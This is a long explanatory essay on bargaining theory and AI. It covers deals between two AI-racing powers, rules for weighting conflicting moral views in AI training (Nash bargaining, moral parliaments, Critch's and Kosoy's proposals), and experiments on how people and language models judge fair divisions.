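One of Forethought's proposals is for the two powers to grow in step and punish each other's small violations before they become large ones. This can work only if each can see what the other is doing, both care enough about the future, and no single violation can be decisive. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals worked in a similar way, with satellites and inspections to check compliance. AI may be a harder case because a software breakthrough could be easy to hide and could quickly give one side a large lead.

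The powers could make a breakaway harder by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither side could attack without fearing retaliation. Each power might likewise leave the other a way to disable its AI systems. The leader would then need a much larger advantage to gain from breaking the deal. But a power that can disable its rival's systems can also strike first, as B was tempted to do. And the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, so an agreement to stay vulnerable needs enforcing too.

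AI might help with enforcement. Each power could give AI systems authority to retaliate automatically, or install systems that would damage its own side if it cheated. The two could also build a joint military force under AI control. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these would work, but admits that decision-makers may find them too strange or untested. Each power would also have to be sure that the other's system worked as intended, and that nobody could secretly take over a joint one.

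AI tools for enforcement should improve, which is a reason to wait for them, but conventional monitoring may get harder in the meantime. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose relies on tracking AI chips, which is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. They warn that a longer delay makes it more likely that these chips will spread and supply chains will become less concentrated. This favours starting with chip monitoring and adding AI-run enforcement only after both sides have tested it.

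An expiry date makes signing less frightening. Forethought notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, also began on interim terms, which its members later renegotiated. But the new terms will reflect the balance of power at that time. If the odds are 90 to 10 when the deal expires, the Nash solution gives the leader 88% of whatever the first deal left undivided. Both powers may therefore start racing as the date approaches, and the agreement could collapse before it expires.

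A smaller deal might be easier to keep. Suppose the winner owes the loser only 500 of the 10,000 units. With even odds, each power values this deal at about 2,180 units, compared with 100 for an unrestricted race. The difference is large because, with logarithmic utility, most of the harm of losing comes from being left with almost nothing, which a modest guarantee prevents. Even a power with a 99% chance of winning would gain by signing. The winner would have to give up only 5% of its resources instead of half, so a much weaker penalty would be enough to make it keep its promise.

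### The case for waiting

People may regret an early deal because they reasoned poorly when they made it, which is different from regretting insurance because nothing went wrong. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold the vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Governments could make a similar mistake with resources that nobody yet knows how to use. If AI also leaves people unable to earn a living by working, they may never recover from such a mistake.

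The parties to an early deal may also be the wrong ones. Forethought's general case is that a deal helps everyone who signs it and hurts nobody else. Other countries may well be better off with two powers to choose between than with a single winner that takes everything. But the claim that they aren't hurt is doubtful if the deal replaces a later settlement in which they would have had a say. Two governments that had already divided the 10,000 units would be reluctant to reopen the division for a third country that later made a good claim.

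Forethought compares early deals to choosing behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which party they will be. The comparison works for two powers, A and B, with equal chances of winning, since neither knows which of them will be the weaker party. But each government knows how many people it represents, and a country with no AI industry already knows it won't win. Uncertainty about the race therefore gives A and B no reason to be fair to anyone but each other.

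Some safeguards could reduce these risks. Forethought suggests testing whether the parties understand what they are signing, limiting what they may do with the resources, and letting a court or a future AI system void deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. Voiding would be risky in a deal between great powers, because whichever one pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to argue that the original terms were a mistake. A simpler safeguard is to cap how much anyone can commit, perhaps at 10% of their future claim. This limits the damage from a bad deal and lets people who will know more decide how to use most of the resources.

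Two evenly matched powers would lose little from a short delay if the odds moved slowly. Going from even odds to 70–30 reduces the surplus by only 447 units, while going from 90–10 to 99–1 reduces it by more than 5,000. The two powers could use the time to consult other countries and their own citizens. Neither can be sure how long it has, though, because a single breakthrough could give one of them an overwhelming lead. They could sign a small guarantee for the loser now and leave the rest of the division open until other countries have joined the talks.

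## Bargaining over the values an AI acts on

A single AI system may have millions of users who disagree about eating meat, assisted dying and how much future generations matter. It can't act on all their moral views at once, so someone has to choose a rule for weighting them.

Developers already use such a rule, usually without stating it. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The developer then trains the system to score well on that model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling the judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors is a way of combining preferences, and may not reflect what society wants.

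*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up users' utilities in the reward model. However, ordinary training doesn't reliably maximise that sum. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), ordinary training guarantees only that the effects of small changes on total welfare cancel out on average across the sources of training data. At the true maximum, the effect would be zero for every source, so after ordinary training, giving some people's data more weight could still raise the total.

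*Negotiative Alignment* (2025) notes that methods designed to respect a range of views usually stop short of formal bargaining. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes "Nash learning from human feedback" as finding the equilibrium of a two-player game, so the name refers to Nash equilibrium rather than Nash bargaining.

### Votes and averages

Philosophers have studied a smaller version of the problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right and gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is true. Their methods can also be applied to a whole society by replacing the credences with the share of people who hold each view.

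*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a view that counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% in a view that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The remaining 20% is in a view that forbids only pork.

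If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie, although she is 60% sure that ordering it is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. A slightly duller dinner matters little even if only humans count, but the slaughter of an animal matters a great deal on some of the other views.

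Maximising expected moral value takes the stakes into account. Each theory gives each option a score, and Kira chooses the option with the highest average score, weighted by her credences. She would probably order the curry. But this requires scoring the theories on a common scale, which may not exist. It can also lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, where an unlikely theory determines the choice because its stakes are so high. For example, a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate Kira's decisions even if she thought it almost certainly false.

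Newberry and Ord prefer a "moral parliament", an idea first suggested by Nick Bostrom. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to Kira's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. An option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so if nobody made a deal, the pie would have a 40% chance. Even a small delegation has something to trade, because it would give up a 10% chance of winning only in return for a concession. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, recommend developing a parliamentary approach for AI.

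The parliament's decisions depend on how its delegates negotiate. An early online discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, stipulated that delegates would not blackmail one another, but noted that nobody had fully specified this rule or decided who sets the agenda.

### Moral theories as bargaining parties

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replaced the parliament's informal talks with the weighted Nash solution. The parties are moral theories, their utilities are the moral values they assign to the available acts, and the bargaining weights are the person's credences in the theories. Because the weights are exponents, dividing a theory into two identical versions with half the credence each doesn't change the outcome. Under the unweighted Nash solution, by contrast, a country could gain by splitting in two.

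The disagreement point is harder to choose, because no real talks can break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates:

- **The worst point:** each theory gets the lowest utility that any available option would give it. A variant looks only at the efficient options.
- **The random dictator:** a lottery picks one theory to decide, with chances equal to the credences.
- **An independent default:** for example, doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best if morality were set aside.

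In the main example, two theories assess three acts, A, B and C, with utilities (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). Lotteries between the acts are also possible. Starting from the worst point, (0, 0), the Nash solution picks B whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. If a small probability moves from B to A, the first theory gains 0.3 for every 0.7 that the second loses. Both start at 0.7, so the move is worth making only if the first theory's weight is more than 7/3 times the second's, which means a credence above 0.7.

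The range is much narrower if the random dictator sets the disagreement point. B is then certain only for credences between about 0.44 and 0.56, because a theory with a higher credence would win the lottery more often, so the bargain must give it more.

| Credence in first theory | Nash from the worst point | Nash from the random dictator | Highest expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | B | B | B |
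| 60% | B | B 88%, A 12% | B |
| 80% | B 67%, A 33% | B 36%, A 64% | A |

Expected moral value also favors the compromise, B, if we take the two theories' scores as comparable. But if one unit on the second theory's scale is worth ten on the first's, then at equal credences C has an expected value of 5 and B has 3.85, so averaging picks C. The Nash solution still picks B because it ignores scale. This is its main advantage over averaging, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that averaging can gain much the same advantage if we first adjust the theories' scores to have equal spread.

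### Framing, stakes and coin tosses

Their most serious objection is that the answer depends on how one divides up decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to work on preventing human extinction or to local homeless people. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. The utilitarian theory cares mainly about the donation, and common-sense morality cares mainly about the killing:

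| | Prevent extinction | Help homeless people |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one | (10, −10) | (−9, −9) |
| Let two die | (9, 9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund the extinction work, which gives both theories a payoff of 9. If she treats the choices separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each, so all four combinations are equally likely and each theory's expected payoff is 0. An AI developer would face the same problem when deciding whether to negotiate one policy for medicine, war and education or three separate ones.

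Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result, if the disagreement point is set by each theory's worst outcome. In another of their examples, a grant-maker gives equal credence to utilitarianism that counts all animals and utilitarianism that counts only humans. Scored by the two theories in that order, cash transfers get (10, 10), leaflets promoting veganism get (20, 0), and eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals gets (15, 9). The Nash solution selects the disease programme. Then someone applies for money to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which scores (−50, 0). This lowers the first theory's worst outcome from 10 to −50, and the Nash solution switches to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding such effects by considering only efficient options when setting the disagreement point.

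They find that stakes make no difference when there are only two options and bargaining starts from the worst point. If someone has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, the Nash solution recommends eating it with 60% probability, however little the person would miss it. With more options, the solution tends to follow each theory on the issues where that theory's stakes are highest, as it did when Jenny took her choices together. The Nash solution also resists fanaticism better than averaging does, though some disagreement points can still let an unlikely theory determine the choice.

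Another objection is that the Nash solution can rank a compromise no higher than a gamble. Many people who can't decide between helping poor people and helping animals would divide their donation, and few of them would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to one cause. The Nash solution can recommend dividing the money, but it ranks the two options equally if each theory's value rises in proportion to the money.

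Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected moral value. In the 2024 version, they described it as neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### Giving each view a share

In *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, Lloyd (2024) applies the idea to AI systems that serve people with different moral views. Lloyd argues that moral parliaments and expected moral value fail to choose attractive compromises, and proposes a target based on bargaining instead. In the example with three acts, a parliament whose delegates voted without making deals would choose between A and C by lot, which at equal credences gives each view 0.5 instead of 0.7. The criticism has less force against Newberry and Ord's parliament, where delegates can agree to support B.

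Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out such a system in detail for one person's decisions. They start from the intuition that someone with 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another should divide a donation 60–40. Maximising expected moral value rarely gives this split. In their example, deworming pills are five times as valuable per dollar as soup kitchens on the first theory, and the second theory reverses that ratio. If the theories' units are comparable, maximising expected value would send all the money to deworming.

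They therefore treat the theories as traders in a market. Each theory owns a share of the money equal to its credence and can spend that share as it likes. At the disagreement point, each theory spends its own share, and the theories depart from this only when a trade would benefit them both.

For example, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which wants more happy people to exist, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, the two theories' utilities are

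u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m and u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m.

If half the money goes to each theory's favourite cause, the effects cancel out and both theories get 0. The Nash solution is to give everything to malaria nets, which gives both theories 3. If Jane's credence in total utilitarianism were 80%, spending in proportion to credence would give total utilitarianism 6 and the other theory −6. Giving everything to nets would then be worse for total utilitarianism than proportional spending, and the Nash solution would put 56% into fertility treatment, 44% into nets and nothing into contraception.

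Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash solution because credences already affect the disagreement point. But a view can then gain by being split into variants. If Jane divided anti-natalism into ten variants with 5% credence each, all with the same utilities, the Nash product would contain its gain ten times, and about 17% of her money would move to contraception. Using credences as weights would fix this.

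When an option can't be divided, each moral theory gets a chance of having its favourite option chosen, instead of money. Suppose a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. One theory values the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Protecting either shaft saves every animal in it but none in the other, while protecting neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. If saving a giraffe counts as 1, a fair lottery between the theories' favourites would give the first theory an expected utility of 15 and the second 7.5. Protecting neither shaft gives them 18 and 9, so they agree to that.

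In some cases, no compromise is possible. Suppose pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save two people, and a theory with 10% credence requires it while one with 90% forbids it. Under the lottery, there would be a 10% chance that the man is pushed. The paper's three authors disagree about whether this is acceptable, so they offer a second version, in which one takes the act with the best chance of winning the lottery. In that version, the minority view has no influence in such cases.

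The choice between these versions matters for AI. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention that if many people face the same choice, randomising gives nearly the same overall result as splitting. Similarly, if an AI system makes similar decisions millions of times, a lottery would give each view roughly its share. That seems reasonable for grants, but in the trolley case the AI would kill the man one time in ten.

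Kaczmarek and colleagues also answer the objection about framing by saying that a person should consider together all the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation at once, so she should treat them as a single choice. This is a good answer for Jenny, but an AI system may be able to plan far more at once than a person can, so its verdicts could change as it became more capable, even if nobody's values changed.

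### When the parties also disagree about facts

Many disputes about what AI should do are partly disputes about what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two parties, such as two states, that build one machine to act for both. If their beliefs differ, both parties can expect to do worse with a machine that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities than with another machine.

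Suppose a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With equal fixed weights, the robot always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30, and each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, they have in effect made a bet, and each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

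Critch proved that any efficient policy has to work like this. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to estimate that party's utility, and gives the party a priority proportional to

its starting weight × the probability it gave to what the machine has observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 90% and 10%. Giving Alice everything is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from splitting. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

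Both parties accept this in advance because each expects to be the better predictor, though at least one of them will often be disappointed. The shift can also become extreme. If Alice gives a 60% probability to each thing the machine observes and Bob gives 50%, weights that started equal become 86% for Alice and 14% for Bob after ten observations. After a hundred, Bob has less than one part in 80 million of the total weight. An AI system that observes the world for years could therefore serve only whoever had the most accurate beliefs at the start, and a poorly informed community could lose its influence over its own future.

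If two powers were each 95% sure of winning the race, an AI following Critch's rule would honour their incompatible bets. Honouring such bets is easier to defend for two governments with expert advisers than for members of the public who have never thought about the question.

The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A machine that gives Alice all the weight is efficient too, so the parties must still bargain over the weights. Critch lists respecting what each party could get without a deal as an unsolved problem.

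### Starting from everyone's death

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested everyone's death as the disagreement point for a bargain among all people alive when a transformative AI is launched, on the assumption that the alternative to a well-aligned AI is one that kills everybody. Any deal must then give each person something they consider better than death.

This guarantee is weak for unpopular people. Suppose a comfortable life is worth 1 to everyone and death is worth 0. Suppose also that a million people would each gain 0.001 if the AI made one notorious person so miserable that their life was worth no more to them than death, and that milder punishments would have proportionally smaller effects. The Nash solution leaves that person with about 0.001, because a million small gains raise the product more than one large loss lowers it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves them with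 about 0.999, which supports Kosoy's view that it would protect such people better.

Kosoy also suggests bargaining in two stages. In the first, the AI ignores what people want to happen in other people's private lives, by treating those wishes as already satisfied. The result becomes the disagreement point for a second round, in which people's full preferences count. In the example, the notorious person would enter the second round with a comfortable life and could veto any punishment. Two people could still agree to each give up something that offended the other.

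When death is the disagreement point, bargaining solutions can give a smaller share of resources to someone who places more value on being alive. Suppose Ann and Ben must divide one unit of resources that both value linearly. Ann thinks life without resources is no better than death, while Ben values being alive as much as he values all the resources. If Ann gets a share a, her gain over death is a and Ben's is 1 + (1 − a). The product of their gains is largest at a = 1, so the Nash solution gives Ann everything. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her two-thirds.

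Some people might also reject every deal. Someone who sincerely believes it would be best if nobody existed will prefer the disagreement point to almost any good future. Kosoy would override at least part of such a person's preferences, and expects few people to hold this view consistently. Before any bargaining, somebody would have to decide which views are too extreme to count, because that decision determines who takes part.

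Future people would count only as far as living people care about them. Kosoy's reasons are practical: an AI can learn only from people who exist, and only their support is needed to launch it. Future people would then be as unprotected as any other group that cannot make threats.

### Systems that use these rules

Researchers have begun to build bargaining rules into AI systems. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that a system should approximate the agreement people would reach, using shortcuts when a full negotiation would take too much effort. Its "virtual bargaining" method prompts a language model to list everyone involved, look for possible actions, including creative ones, simulate a negotiation for mutual benefit, and treat the outcome as the moral answer. These steps don't specify a bargaining solution or what happens if the simulated negotiation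 fails. Theorists disagree about both, and the method leaves them to the model's default behavior.

Other methods put the rule into training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Zhong and colleagues that learns a separate reward for each party from its comparisons, then trains one system to maximise the Nash product, the sum, or an egalitarian measure. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a formula that covers a whole range of rules. If r₁ to rₘ are the rewards for m groups or objectives and α₁ to αₘ are their weights, the combined reward is

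r = (α₁r₁ᵖ + … + αₘrₘᵖ)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1.

At p = 1 this is a weighted sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the weighted Nash product, and for very negative p it depends almost entirely on the worst-off group. Suppose one answer gives two equally weighted groups rewards of 1 and 9, and another gives each group 4. The first answer has the higher sum, the second has the higher Nash product, and the two answers tie at p = ½. The paper suggests that developers could learn p from data, but data on what people choose can't show how much a minority's reward should count.

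The formula also uses a reward of zero as its disagreement point. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so a developer has to choose one, and that choice affects the result just as the baseline did in the race between A and B.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) gives some evidence of what happens in practice, from simulated games in which learning agents share resources. The researchers chose between training methods by either the group's total return or its Nash welfare. They measured Nash welfare as, in effect, a geometric mean, which is an average based on the product of the agents' returns, after adding 5 to each return. In a game about harvesting apples, the method with the highest total produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The method with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples and a Nash welfare of 270, so the agents harvested about 4% fewer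 apples but shared them far more evenly.

In another harvesting game, the settings with the highest Nash welfare made agents equal by cutting their output to that of an ordinary learning method. For one of the training methods in the apple game, the settings chosen for Nash welfare still left one agent with nothing. The added constant makes this possible, since without it a single zero would make the whole product zero. The researchers could also read the agents' returns directly as simple counts, whereas a developer has to infer what people value.

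### Misreporting

People have a reason to misstate their values if the outcome depends on what they report. In the example with acts A, B and C, suppose each view has half the weight and supporters of the second view report that B is worth 0.4 to them, when its true value is 0.7. The Nash solution then chooses B with a probability of 83% and C with 17%. The second side's true utility rises to 0.75 and the first side's falls to 0.58. If both sides lie like this, B appears worse than a coin toss between A and C, so the solution chooses the toss. Each side then gets 0.5, instead of the 0.7 it would have got from B if both had told the truth.

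Critch warns that parties may also exaggerate what they could get without a deal, or misreport their beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to them. Under a rule that rewards good predictions, a party that misreports its beliefs could lose influence later, which discourages some lies.

Kosoy suggests giving everyone an AI lawyer to bargain for them, so that skilled negotiators have no advantage. But a lawyer could claim that its client would rather die than accept a moderately good outcome, to try to get a better one. If enough lawyers did this, no deal would appear possible. Kosoy's other ideas include reliable lie detectors and learning people's values from what they did before they had any reason to mislead the AI. Learning from past behaviour looks more practical, though it would miss any later change of mind and may be a poor guide to the values people would endorse.

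### Are values utilities?

All these methods assume that a utility function can represent a moral view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that preferences leave out much of what values mean, and that utility functions don't allow for values that can't be compared. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine, even after the salary for one rises slightly. If each career had a utility, either one would be better or they would be equal, and if they were equal, a small raise would decide the matter.

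Absolute prohibitions cause a similar problem. Suppose a group believes that no benefit could justify even a 1% chance of torturing someone. No finite utility for torture can represent that belief, and the group would reject any lottery that included torture. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they don't know how to extend their model to theories that treat risk this way. Developers could exclude the forbidden acts first and bargain over the rest, but every group would then have an incentive to call its preferences absolute.

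Others object to combining moral views at all. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts between values should stay visible when people deliberate. This is good advice for a chatbot, which can explain several positions and let the user decide. It is less helpful for a system that has to allocate hospital beds, because even if the system disclosed the disagreement, it would still have to act on some weighting of the competing values.

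*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further and says that no single system can be fairly aligned with many stakeholders, citing separate work by its authors. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) prefers many systems under different authorities to one system that represents everybody. Having many systems would work well for decisions that affect only a system's own users, and it would let communities live by values that others reject. But communities would then have to settle what each system may do to outsiders, instead of how to weight views inside one system. Communities that disagreed about whether animals have rights could each have their own AI, but they would still have to agree on whether one community's system could run a factory farm next to another community.

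## How people and AI systems divide gains in experiments

A rule for dividing AI's gains, or for weighting values inside an AI system, will last longer if people find its results fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose between the results of two such rules, the largest-total solution and the Nash solution.

### What outsiders judge fair

The participants, American adults recruited online, imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each of which would help three equally large groups by different amounts. Depending on the version, the benefit was a cheaper medical visit, a shorter wait, a shorter journey or extra years of life. Participants then judged which proposal was the "best compromise".

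In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. Another would cut it by $51 for each group. The first proposal saves more in total ($203 versus $153), but the second has the larger product of savings (132,651 versus 10,201).

The main test used only benefits of 1, 51 and 101. Of the 19,657 possible scenarios of this kind, the two rules disagree in just 162, and the researchers used 18 scenarios where they disagree. There were 102 participants in each of four conditions. Some saw only numbers, while others also saw charts in which the proposal with the largest total covered the largest area, or the proposal with the largest product filled the largest volume. Each condition produced 216 answers:

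| What participants saw | Chose the Nash proposal | Chose the largest total | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |

Support for the Nash proposal was strongest among participants who saw the area chart, even though the chart should have helped the largest-total solution. Participants who saw only numbers may have found the task hard. When both rules favoured the same proposal, they chose it in only 42% of their answers, compared with 64% to 76% in the other conditions. Random guessing would give 33%.

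This is good evidence that people dislike the largest total when it leaves a group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for the Nash solution in particular. With these three numbers, any proposal that gives some group only 1 has a product of at most 10,201, and any proposal that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651. Someone who cared only about the worst-off group would therefore have had no reason to reject the Nash proposal. However, Moore and colleagues also compared the Nash solution separately with a rule that helps the worst-off group most and with rules that subtract a penalty for inequality, and people still preferred the Nash proposal.

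The experiment also couldn't test independence of scale, the axiom that most clearly separates the Nash solution from equal gains, because all three groups received the same benefit in the same units. The groups were always the same size in the main test, none of the participants belonged to them, and asking participants for a "compromise" may have steered them away from choosing the largest total.

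The researchers put the same questions to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4 chose the Nash proposal over the one with the largest total even more often than people did. But in the main set of scenarios, when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 picked it significantly more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. Smaller models performed close to chance. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

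Other experiments show that people's judgements about a division depend on its setting. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked outsiders for the morally best split of a fixed amount between two parties. In one study the parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another they could trade with a third party instead. The outsiders overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the setting was a donation, outsiders favoured the disadvantaged party. People might accept an unequal split of profits between an AI lab and a chipmaker, but reject the same split if they saw the money as a windfall for humanity.

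Outsiders also consider contribution when they divide money among other people. The economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen asked people to divide money among three others, whose contributions were worth different amounts in different combinations. On average, people recommended a division between an equal split and the Shapley value. In the earlier example, the Shapley value gave the lab 50, the chipmaker 30 and the state 20. A division halfway between that and an equal split would give them about 42, 32 and 27. The experiment provides some support for paying by contribution, but it also suggests that most people would find the pure Shapley value too harsh on a party that adds little.

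In a 2022 study at DeepMind, Raphael Koster and colleagues let people vote on how to share gains they had helped to produce. Players started with unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew before it was divided among them. An AI system designed a scheme for dividing the fund that would win votes, and most players preferred it to familiar schemes such as equal shares or shares proportional to contributions. The AI's scheme considered what share of their own money players had contributed, so it rewarded poor players who put in a large share and paid little to players who held back. But winning a majority vote is easier than reaching a bargain, which requires everyone to agree.

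### Which axioms survive when money is at stake

*Two-person bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) reports an experiment in which thirty pairs of people bargained for themselves under three sets of conditions designed to test Nash's axioms. Their agreements fitted symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives but consistently violated independence of scale. Nydegger and Owen suggested that people compare their gains with the other person's whenever they can.

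A defender of the Nash solution could reply that equal amounts of money need not be equal amounts of utility. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf designed a 1979 experiment to address this (reviewed in Roth and Malouf 1982). Pairs divided lottery tickets, and each person's tickets gave them a chance of winning their own prize. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, a 60% chance of winning has a utility of 0.6, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Changing the size of a prize only rescales that person's utility, so under the Nash solution it shouldn't affect how the pair divides the tickets.

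Suppose two people are dividing lottery tickets, and one could win $5 while the other could win $20. The Nash solution gives each person half the tickets, but equal expected winnings would require 80% to go to the person with the smaller prize. Roth and Malouf found that people who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets equally, while people who knew both prizes moved towards equal expected winnings. Navarro and Veszteg (2025), in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, also found that independence of scale held when payoffs were private information, but not in general.

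The earlier experiment by Navarro and Veszteg, in which pairs of people in Paris and Tokyo divided virtual hens, shows how strongly people favor equal earnings. When both people's hens laid one egg each, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. When one person's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, the most common agreement gave the first person 50 hens and the second 100, so that both earned the same.

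Some versions of the experiment taxed one person's earnings above a certain level, which removed part of the feasible set. When the tax left the usual agreements available, it had no significant effect on earnings, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. In two versions the tax ruled out the usual equal split, and the taxed person earned less, which is consistent with monotonicity. The participants avoided the conflict between these two axioms by ignoring independence of scale.

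An equal split of the money matched 46% of all agreements exactly. The Nash solution matched 28%, equal gains over the no-deal payoffs 24%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 13%. Some agreements matched more than one rule because the rules sometimes give the same answer.

Equality had a price in the five versions where one person could earn more than an equal share by refusing to agree:

| What the stronger person gave up by accepting an equal split | Share of agreements that were equal |
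|---|---|
| 17% of the no-deal payoff | 32% |
| 44% | about 19% |
| 62% | 0% |

Pairs also reached a deal less often in these versions, 77% to 87% of the time compared with 87% to 99% in the others. In most failures across the whole experiment, the weaker person refused to earn less than the stronger one, even when the stronger one's first offer was better than no deal. Navarro and Veszteg suspect these people were willing to give up money to show that they had a veto.

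### Nash against equal gains

Equal splits of a fixed sum are weak evidence of which rule people follow, because several rules often lead to the same split. In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021) designed an experiment in which the Nash solution and equal gains lead to very different outcomes. A buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree on how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

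A buyer with 315 tokens could easily afford the quantity with the largest total gain, and both rules then split that gain equally. A buyer with only 60 or 30 tokens could not. Once such a buyer has offered every token, the pair can raise the total only by having the seller produce more for the same payment, which helps the buyer and costs the seller. The Nash solution goes further in this direction than equal gains does:

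| Buyer's tokens | Buyer's gain: Nash | Buyer's gain: equal gains | Buyer's gain: observed | Total gain: Nash | Total gain: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 103.0 | 102.1 |
| 60 | 58.2 | 41.7 | 42.1 | 91.5 | 82.8 |
| 30 | 54.4 | 26.0 | 28.1 | 74.0 | 53.2 |

The observed gains are close to the equal-gains solution throughout. With 30 tokens, pairs' total gains were 28% lower than under the Nash solution. This doesn't make their deals inefficient, since moving to the Nash solution would have left the sellers worse off. Adding bargaining weights could make the Nash solution fit the results, but the buyer's weight would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.31 with 60 tokens and to 0.15 with 30, and the theory doesn't explain why it should.

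Buyers and sellers both opened with offers that favoured themselves. Buyers who made the first offer asked for a share about 9 percentage points larger than they finally got. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the equal split came from haggling, not from an inherent desire for fairness. Bargainers may stop at an equal split simply because it is an obvious place to settle.

But people don't always choose equality. Duffy and colleagues describe an experiment by Galeotti and others in which pairs had to agree on one of two or three fixed allocations. A substantial proportion chose an unequal allocation with the largest total, even when an equal and efficient one was available. The largest-total solution had more support here than in the health department scenarios, perhaps because the unequal allocations in those scenarios often left somebody with almost nothing.

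### AI systems as negotiators

Several 2026 tests of how well language models bargain mostly measure success rather than fairness. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts nine language models into a small market with programs that use fixed rules, search or learned strategies, and compares their profits. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply contracts in which one side has private information. It records how often the agents reach a deal, how long they take and how much of the possible surplus they achieve. It compares them with fully rational, self-interested bargainers, who in theory would agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. An agent could score well on all these measures and still leave the other side with very little.

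*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) uses the Nash solution as a target. Its system, which is not a language model, takes a description of two parties and proposes a utility for each, as an arbitrator would, instead of haggling. Standard models trained on one collection of human negotiations scored close to zero on a measure of closeness to the Nash solution. The paper's own model, when steered towards that solution, scored 54% on the same collection and 89% on another, and never gave a party less than it could get elsewhere.

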